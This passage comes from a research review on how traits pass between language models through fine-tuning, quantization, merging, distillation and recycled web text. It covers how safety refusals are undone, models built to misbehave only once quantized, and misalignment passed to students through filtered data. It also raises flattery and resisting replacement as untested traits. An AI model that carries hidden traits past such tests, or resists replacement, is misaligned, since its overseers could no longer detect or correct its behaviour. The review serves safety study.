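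Their other test is more convincing. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the second round of training was meant to reverse the first, the test shows that safety training is easy to undo, but not that it wears off under harmless training.

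*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. The examples that push a model back most are those whose target answers differ most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted. This would explain why training on a model's own answers did so little harm.

The wording of refusals may be another weakness. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and half of its replies began with the same four words. They also found that a model learns a fixed refusal in roughly 100 training steps, about as fast as it learns a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model seems to attach a stock phrase to a type of request without learning much about why it should refuse.

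The researchers therefore tried safety training with varied replies that explained what was wrong with each request. A Mistral model trained on blunt refusals gave harmful answers to 23.9% of dangerous requests, rising to 86.5% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. With the explanatory replies, the rate rose from 10.5% to 70.1%. Harmful answers were less common at both stages, but most of the protection still disappeared.

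Safety training lasts longer when its data differ from the data used in later fine-tuning, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). A company that publishes a model's weights can't control what data others use to fine-tune it.

### Quantized copies

Quantization involves no new data, and a copy quantized to 8 bits per weight behaves nearly the same as the original. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their quantized copies. With the 8-bit copies, the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes cancelled out and the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly.

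At 4 bits, where each weight takes one of 16 values, two of the models changed in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals), down from 45.0%, and refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The model then produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

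Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights made almost no difference on average. Reversing the errors tended to reverse the effect, and halving them roughly halved it. The change therefore comes from the exact pattern of rounding, which depends on the quantization program. A second 4-bit program changed neither model. So everyone who quantizes the same parent with the same program and settings will get copies with the same shift in behaviour.

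A larger model kept its refusals under much heavier compression. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at precisions from 16 bits per weight down to about one. At every level, the quantized model refused 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Its open-ended answers contained unprompted stereotypes about a quarter of the time, so this behaviour appears to have survived compression too. Ferrara describes increased bias as the main side effect of quantization but acknowledges that the evidence for an increase is provisional. One automated judge found that stereotypes increased with compression, while an independent one found them in 24% of answers at four bits and 27% at one bit.

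Quantization can also reveal behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose. Kaya cites earlier work on models that are harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized. Safety tests on a parent model therefore don't guarantee that its quantized copies are safe.

### Merging as inheritance from several parents

If a trait changes in proportion to the weights, a model made by averaging two parents will fall halfway between them. Nineteenth-century biologists thought that animals inherited traits in this way, and the idea has a well-known problem. If parents' scores vary with variance $\sigma^2$ and they pair at random, the average of two parents has variance

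$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Half of the variation disappears in each generation, so selection soon has little left to act on. Animals avoid this because they pass on their genes whole.

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, designed a merging method called M2N2 that preserves more variety. It picks a random point in the list of weights and mixes the parents in one ratio before that point and the opposite ratio after it, so a child can inherit mostly from one parent before the point and mostly from the other after it. Each test question carries a limited amount of credit, shared among the models that answer it well, so a model gains most by answering questions that the others cannot. When choosing a second parent, the method favours one that is strong where the first is weak.

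Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a maths model with a web-shopping model, both derivatives of Llama 2. The maths model had scored 74 on a maths test and 0 on a shopping test, while the shopping model had scored 6 on maths and 89 on shopping. With no further training, the merged model scored 40 on maths and 87 on shopping, so it kept about half of the maths model's skill and nearly all of the shopping model's.

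A trait can survive many rounds of selection that never test for it. In another experiment, the same researchers merged several image generators and selected the merged models only for how well they followed Japanese captions. The final model could still follow English captions because its parent models could.

Recombination may improve models less than selection does. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten specialists from one Gemma model, then evolved them for ten generations by merging models, adding random noise to the weights and keeping mostly those that performed best on 200 examples of a task. On school maths problems, the best evolved model scored 49%, against 41% for the best specialist. In an extended version that also pools the answers of three models, choosing the survivors at random reduced performance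 by 14.7% on average, while leaving out merging reduced it by 3.7%. The second figure probably understates the value of merging, because the starting population already consisted of random mixtures of the specialists.

A similar caution applies to the results in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026). Dai, Meinardus and colleagues evolved merged models alongside a growing set of tasks that another model wrote. They counted a question as covered if at least one model in a group answered it correctly. Eight of their evolved 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models improved coverage by 9.8% over a single 72-billion-parameter model that had one attempt. Their advantage over an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that had eight attempts was only 0.6%, and this advantage averaged 2% across four model families.

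*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that merging models trained on human preferences often produces a model that scores better overall than either parent. One parent's behaviour can also dominate. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), every merged model inherited refusal but largely lost a classification skill, because refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as classification training had.

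Safety fared worse when the other parent was an untuned base model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging chat models back towards their base models, which had no safety training, lowered the chat models' scores on a test of toxic text to about the base models' level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, which both parents had, barely moved.

Merging works only between fairly similar models. Abrantes and colleagues speculate that models could therefore split into species, meaning groups whose members can merge with each other but not with other models. They have not tested this.

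### Durable, fragile and unmeasured traits

The kind of trait is an unreliable guide to whether it will survive changes to a model's weights. Traits that come from pretraining, such as broad biases and factual knowledge, seem fairly durable, and refusals are often fragile, but the public Llama derivatives lost more knowledge than safety, and refusal dominated in one set of merges. Survival may depend more on how much data instilled the trait, how far training on that data moved the weights and what the next developer trains on.

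Nobody appears to have published a regression of derivatives' behaviour on their parents' across many separately trained base models, for any behaviour. Flattery, encouraging attachment and resisting replacement seem to lack even the before-and-after measurements that exist for refusals. A regression of this kind would be feasible with small models. Twenty base models, three shared datasets and three random seeds would require 180 fine-tuning runs, six times as many as Fraser and colleagues carried out.

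Most of these experiments also apply only one or two modifications. A model like Heron-Clinic's laptop version has gone through chat training, an adapter, a merge and quantization. There is little evidence on whether the changes at each step accumulate, cancel out or level off.

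## How do traits pass from a teacher model to a student?

Plover, the rival firm's model, can resemble Heron-Chat without inheriting any of its weights, because Plover's developer trained it on Heron-Chat's answers. Most of what distillation passes on is visible in those answers. Since 2025, however, researchers have shown that some traits also pass through data that seem unrelated to them, and they disagree about when and why this happens.

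### Distillation on text and on probabilities

The simplest form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. A developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. At each position in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher produced. For $N$ tokens, the loss is

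$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

Here $p_S$ is the student's probability, $x$ is the prompt, $y_n$ is the teacher's $n$th token and $y_{<n}$ is the text before it.

Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the text leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Suppose Heron-Chat completes "The best pet is a" with "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "owl" 10%. One answer contains one of those words. A developer with access to the probabilities can train the student on all three numbers at once, using a measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

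$$D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. If Plover gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.05. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a version in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities for each position, so the student never trains on a word the teacher wrote. This method passed on traits in fewer training steps than sampled text did, because each position carries more information. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which a company can withhold, and two models that tokenize text in much the same way.

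A student can learn anything that shows in the teacher's answers, including facts, steps of reasoning, layout, tone and refusals. If Heron-Chat starts every reply with a compliment, Plover will probably learn to do so too, whatever weights it started from. The student's developer has a good deal of control over this kind of inheritance and can delete unwanted compliments before training.

### Subliminal learning

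A trait can pass from teacher to student even after researchers remove its visible signs from the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le, James Chua and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in 2026, and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, the teacher is a chat model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, which tells it that it loves owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they ask this copy to name its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

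A control student trains on number lists from the same model without the owl prompt. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the teacher's trait from the effect of training on numbers at all. Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and fine-tuned some teachers instead of prompting them. They passed on misalignment as well as animal preferences. Misalignment is a general tendency to behave in ways that developers would reject, and students acquired it from data that had been filtered to remove any sign of it.

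In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original study used. Each teacher produced 30,000 number lists, of which 10,000 were used for training. The effect reappeared and was sometimes very large. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump instead of an animal, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control.

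The effect was also uneven. After training on numbers from teachers prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less well than numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not repeat the misalignment experiment, so their replication supports only the transfer of preferences.

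Training on the numbers also reduced the share of Qwen's replies that cleanly named an animal from about 99% to about 50%. Similarly, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), many students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet put the teacher's animal into stories and everyday answers. An experiment that uses only the direct question can therefore miss most of the transfer.

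Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a fresh copy of the original model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the extra skill, stayed at the original model's accuracy of 26.6%.

### Why a shared starting point helps

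Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a form that makes the reason easy to see. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that the teacher's training moved them by $\Delta_T$. If the movement is small, the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is approximately

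$$z(\theta_0 + \Delta_T) - z(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta_T$$

where $z$ stands for the outputs and the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A small gradient step that shrinks the squared gap moves the student by

$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta_T$$

with step size $\eta$. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point the same way:

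$$\Delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall. It moves partly in the teacher's direction unless $J\Delta_T$ is zero, which means that the teacher's change did not affect the outputs. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait.

The guarantee can be weak, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the teacher's weights moved by $(3, -1)$ and the model's only output depends on the weights in the proportions $J = (1, 2)$. The output gap is then $3 - 2 = 1$, and the student moves in the direction $(1, 2)$. Its first weight moves the same way as the teacher's, but its second moves the opposite way. The dot product of the two movements is still positive, at 1, but a trait that depended only on the second weight would move in the opposite direction from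 the teacher's.

The theorem covers one small step, but real distillation takes many, and $J$ changes along the way. Zhang and Chen note that the later steps aren't guaranteed to stay aligned. In their small networks, the student improved as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, then got worse once the teacher had moved too far. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect or guarantee anything for a student with different starting weights. Strictly, it doesn't apply to the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. The theorem does fit the teachers that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned.

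In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested trait transfer over many training steps, using a small network with 13 outputs. Ten outputs stood for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits through the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's other three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would get 10%.

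About 78% of the training steps toward matching the meaningless outputs also very slightly improved digit recognition. On average, the steps were nearly at a right angle to the direction that would improve digit recognition (the mean cosine was 0.0075). When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight alignment from every step, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped to 10%. Practically all of the transfer therefore came from a tiny bias repeated throughout training.

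In networks of this kind, the teacher and student appear to need the same starting weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) call this a strict prerequisite in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They trace the transfer to hidden layers that feed both the digit outputs and the meaningless ones. When the starting weights match, an error in the meaningless outputs sends a correction back through the same connections that the teacher's training altered. Otherwise the connections don't match, and the correction is as likely to hurt as to help.

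Sharing starting weights isn't enough for a trait to pass, though. Zhang and Chen trained teachers on digits and pictures of clothing, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. Students with the same starting weights were then trained to match the teachers' outputs on digits only. In a narrow network, the student mixed up trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher did. In a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the student hardly ever did, because the change that caused the confusion didn't affect the teacher's digit outputs.

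### How numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for prompted teachers based on activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed set of amounts added to those activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues measured how the prompt "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generated shifts the student's. The two shifts became more similar as training went on.

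When they then removed the shift from a prompted teacher while it generated numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model made it favour cats, and cancelling the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. Adding the prompt's vector directly to a model could also predict when distillation would fail. It did not make Qwen favour four of the 16 animals they tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and distillation didn't pass on those preferences either.

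On this account, a cat prompt changes what the model writes about animals and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that trains on the numbers can reproduce the side effect most easily by learning the vector behind it, which also brings the liking for cats. Another model's numbers are less useful because its vector for cats has different side effects.

The side effects could be meaningful or accidental. A prompt about cats might make the number nine more likely because cats proverbially have nine lives, a link that any model could learn from human text. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that accidental links matter more, and that for this purpose a teacher behaves much like a random network. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. If the links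 were meaningful, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The result favours accidental links but isn't conclusive, since noise might also make a model easier to change in any direction.

The two accounts are consistent except on one point. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of teachers biased with a steering vector imitate the vector, but students of prompted teachers do not. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compared the student with. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the prompt caused while the teacher was producing numbers, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector built from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which might differ from that shift. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, and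 the difference in measurement wouldn't explain that.

### Is it an artefact of adapters?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the usual way of training an adapter. It also reports that the effect weakened or disappeared when a student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training, so a preference inherited this way could be lost when someone edits the system prompt.

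Feng and colleagues dispute the earlier finding that transfer peaks at middling adapter ranks. An adapter's rank sets how many directions of change it allows, and the best learning rate depends on the rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest-rank adapters showed the most transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

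Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. Penalties that kept the student's changes small also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that all of these favour simple solutions. A large update can fit thousands of number lists one by one, whereas a tightly limited one has to rely on what the lists have in common, which is the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, using plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought inadequate.

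So the effect isn't limited to adapters, but the choice of experimental settings can easily make it look universal or non-existent. This matters especially for open-weight models, because small adapters are a common way to train them and need little compute.

### Do teacher and student need a common origin?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of preferences through numbers between models with different origins, but Tang and colleagues conclude that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data or architecture. Tang and colleagues worked with small base models, chiefly Pythia-160M, whose histories they could vary one part at a time. Some published versions of Pythia that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained their own. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many ended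 up more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than any control student was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

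Rarely would more than about 2% of the students in the last row beat every control by chance, so the transfer between unrelated models is real. It is usually tiny, however, and the median excludes students that did not beat the controls. A gain of 0.8 percentage points is easy to overlook in an experiment that counts how often a student says "owl". Feng and colleagues also found that transfer between different base models occurs but is weak. Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from researchers asking different questions. Some transfer can occur without a common origin, but a common origin greatly increases the amount.

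The difference is smaller in some models. Among OLMo models with a billion parameters, the median gain was 9.6 points between identical models and 2.5 points between models with different starting weights and training text. The median was 2.1 points for models that shared starting weights but not training text, so shared starting weights alone gave no advantage there. A few unrelated Pythia pairs also showed large effects, up to 61 points, although the strongest results often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

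How often a teacher uses each number may explain some of the transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn in the same proportions, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, the scrambled lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models. In OLMo they kept 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling removed most of the transfer. If a preference shows up in how often a teacher uses each number, a student may need less information about the teacher's particular quirks to pick it up.

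When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, a common origin did not consistently help traits transfer. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This route is less hidden than it seems, because the teacher's probabilities included a raised value for the word "bear" and the student trained on that value, even though the training text never mentioned bears. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation in one version of the experiment, almost none of the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M remained.

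Traits also pass between model families more easily through ordinary English than through numbers. In a method called phantom transfer, researchers prompt a teacher model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and have it answer everyday instructions. They then filter out every answer that refers to it, including any in which another language model detects a hint. Students from other families still acquire the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces in the filtered text that people and language models can often identify, so the students may be learning the preference from visible content, in very small amounts.

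A teacher can even influence a student without writing anything. Logit-linear selection starts from an existing set of prompts $p$, each with a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$. It scores each pair by how much a trait prompt $s$ raises the teacher's preference for $r^+$:

$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

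Here $\pi$ is the teacher's probability. Students trained only on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait, even when they belong to a different model family. Developers increasingly use models to filter and grade training data, and any of those models could pass traits to the student this way.

### Inheritance from outside the family tree

Distillation gives a model a second source of inherited traits, one outside the line of its weights, so a regression of derivatives on their parents should include the teacher too:

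$$y_i = a + b_W x_i + b_T t_i + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the weight parent's score on a trait, $t_i$ is the teacher's score, and the slopes $b_W$ and $b_T$ measure how much each contributes. If developers tend to choose teachers that resemble the weight parent, leaving out the teacher makes the estimate of $b_W$ misleading, much as shared fine-tuning data does.

Such pairings are probably common. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher because distillation then works better. Two derivatives of the same Qwen base model would also have a common origin, even if their developers worked independently. Horizontal inheritance of hidden traits should therefore be strongest between close relatives, where it is also hardest to distinguish from vertical inheritance. Traits that show in the text can pass between any two models. They can also pass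 unintentionally, when a model's text reaches later models through the public web.

Students do not copy their teachers' traits exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could make its student's probability of naming green rise more than its probability of naming emerald. The gains clustered among similar answers, so students often inherited the general kind of preference but not the specific one. If flattery or attachment passed on in the same way, students might acquire a related habit that a test for the original would not detect.

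A student that shows no sign of a trait may still have trained on data that carry it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt $s$ that makes a teacher's number lists most probable. On average, the loss for a candidate prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + D\big(p(\cdot \mid s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $s^*$ is the prompt the teacher really had and $H$ is the randomness of the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on $s$. The divergence is smallest when $s$ equals $s^*$, so in principle the numbers identify the prompt. In practice, the method produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Van der Weijden and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing.

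Hu and colleagues' method also recovered the animal from data that had no effect on the student. The student did acquire the preference when they changed how it trained, for example by adjusting only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. Tang and colleagues found that Pythia-160M transmitted its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A developer who trains one student on a dataset and finds nothing wrong therefore has not shown that the dataset is harmless to other models.

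These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as favourite animals or colours. Cloud and colleagues' work on misalignment suggests that more serious traits can also pass from teacher to student, but there is little direct evidence about whether tendencies to flatter, encourage attachment or resist replacement do.

### Distillation between companies

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious, and the most detailed public accusations come from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people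 may use Claude.

In June 2026 Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had run 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI*). It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The two counts may overlap.

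*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. It quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate in itself, so the dispute is over permission and over what happened. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they count questions put to Claude, not examples used in training. Comparing the models' weights would not settle the matter either.

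If the accusations are right, Claude has descendants that would not appear in a family tree based on weights. Those models probably inherited mostly what Claude's answers showed openly, such as ways of solving problems and writing code. They would have learned from text instead of probabilities, and from a teacher with a different origin. In the experiments, hidden preferences passed most weakly under these conditions. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible because whoever collects the answers chooses the questions and can discard the refusals. A collector who kept the refusals in the training data would probably pass on some of Claude's caution.

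## What happens when model outputs return to training data?

A model can influence later models even if nobody chooses it as a parent or a teacher. Suppose a travel blogger asks Heron-Chat for five versions of a hotel review and publishes the best one. A year later, a web crawler copies the page into an archive, and several companies, including Plover's, train new base models on that archive. What the new models learn from Heron depends on what it tends to write and on which of its outputs people keep.

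Text that goes through this loop can change in two ways. Rare words, facts and styles can drop out by chance, because each generation of models learns from a finite sample of what the previous one could have written. People and software also change the text by choosing what to publish, rank highly or filter out. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calls the first process drift and the second selection, as biologists do.

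### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave the loss its usual name, model collapse. Early on, models lose information about improbable events. Later they converge on outputs that have little in common with the original data and often vary much less.

The simplest example is a model that learns only a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each generation draws $n$ samples $x_i$ from the previous model's curve, then fits a new curve using the mean $\bar{x}$ and variance of those samples:

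$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\big] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

The new variance is slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. This loss compounds, so after $t$ generations with $n$ samples each, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^t$ times the original. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and about 37% remains after 100 generations.

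Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the shortfall. The average variance across many runs then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one run still eventually falls to zero. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, while a few runs with unusually high variance keep the average up.

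Population genetics has the same formula. In its standard model of drift, the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of size $n$ from the last. Diversity $H$ is the chance that two random draws differ, and it declines as

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) drew attention to this link. Gilestro showed that a learner that only copies the frequencies in its parent's output follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly.

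Drift doesn't favour any particular trait. Riis proved that when model outputs are reused without filtering, a rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. But if a batch of training text replaces everything before it, any word missing from that batch is lost for good. A word with frequency $p$ has a $(1-p)^M$ chance of being missing from a batch of $M$ tokens. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, that chance is 14% in a batch of 20,000 tokens.

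By this arithmetic alone, a web with a billion independent samples per generation would take about ten million generations to lose 1% of its diversity. Real models depart from the formula because they do not copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro found that small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of diversity. An image generator instead favoured its most common outputs and went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen generations.

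Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it rewrite the dataset by continuing each passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on the result, repeating the process for later generations. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The model trained on real articles scored 34, and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor. Part of the loss probably came from how the researchers generated text rather than from drift. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so would have favoured common phrases even with unlimited samples.

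### Keeping the old data

The harshest of these experiments discard all earlier data at each generation, but most old web pages stay available when a new model comes out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) used a statistical model to compare several ways of choosing training data. Training on the outputs of the last few generations delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When each generation trained on the real data and the outputs of all earlier generations, quality declined at first and then quickly levelled off.

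A small amount of fresh human data can preserve much of the diversity. Gilestro treats it as immigration into a population. If each generation trains on $n$ samples from its parent and a much smaller number $m$ of verified real samples, diversity settles at

$$H_{\text{eq}} \approx H^{*}\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where $H^*$ is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. The size of the inherited sample does not appear in the formula, so what matters is the number of real samples and not their share. On this account, a growing proportion of AI text does little harm if the amount of new human text holds steady and developers can recognise it.

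But this measure of diversity mostly reflects common items, and rare ones need far more real data to survive. An item with frequency $p$ appears at least once among $m$ real samples with probability of about $1-e^{-mp}$. Something found in one document in 10,000 therefore has only a 63% chance of appearing in a given generation's 10,000 real documents. Real data about other subjects don't help. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items divided into ten topics, using all the real data for one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same amount evenly across topics preserved 7%.

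Drift is therefore unlikely to spread traits that promote persistence. It makes models blander, but it is as likely to remove a trait that keeps users attached as to spread it.

### When people choose which outputs to keep

Selection has a direction, and Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where it leads. Their example was image generators that offer four pictures for each request, of which the user keeps one. In their model, a chooser sees $K$ outputs from the current model $p_t$ and picks output $x_k$ with probability

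$$P(x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward, a number for how much the chooser likes $x$. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. When $K$ is very large, it produces each output with probability

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Suppose 10% of Heron's answers open with a compliment, and choosers give those answers twice the weight of the others. The average weight is 1.1, so the share with compliments rises to 0.2/1.1, or 18%, in the first round. It reaches 31% in the second round, 47% in the third and 99% in the tenth. If choosers see only two answers at a time, the first round raises the share to 13% instead of 18%, so having fewer answers to choose from slows the process.

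Biologists use an equation of the same form for natural selection, with $e^r$ as fitness. The average of $e^r$ grows in each round by its variance divided by its current average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Change is therefore fastest when outputs differ most in how much people like them, and it stops when people like them all equally. For smaller $K$, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the increase is at least $(K-1)/K$ times the variance, divided by the highest possible value of $e^r$.

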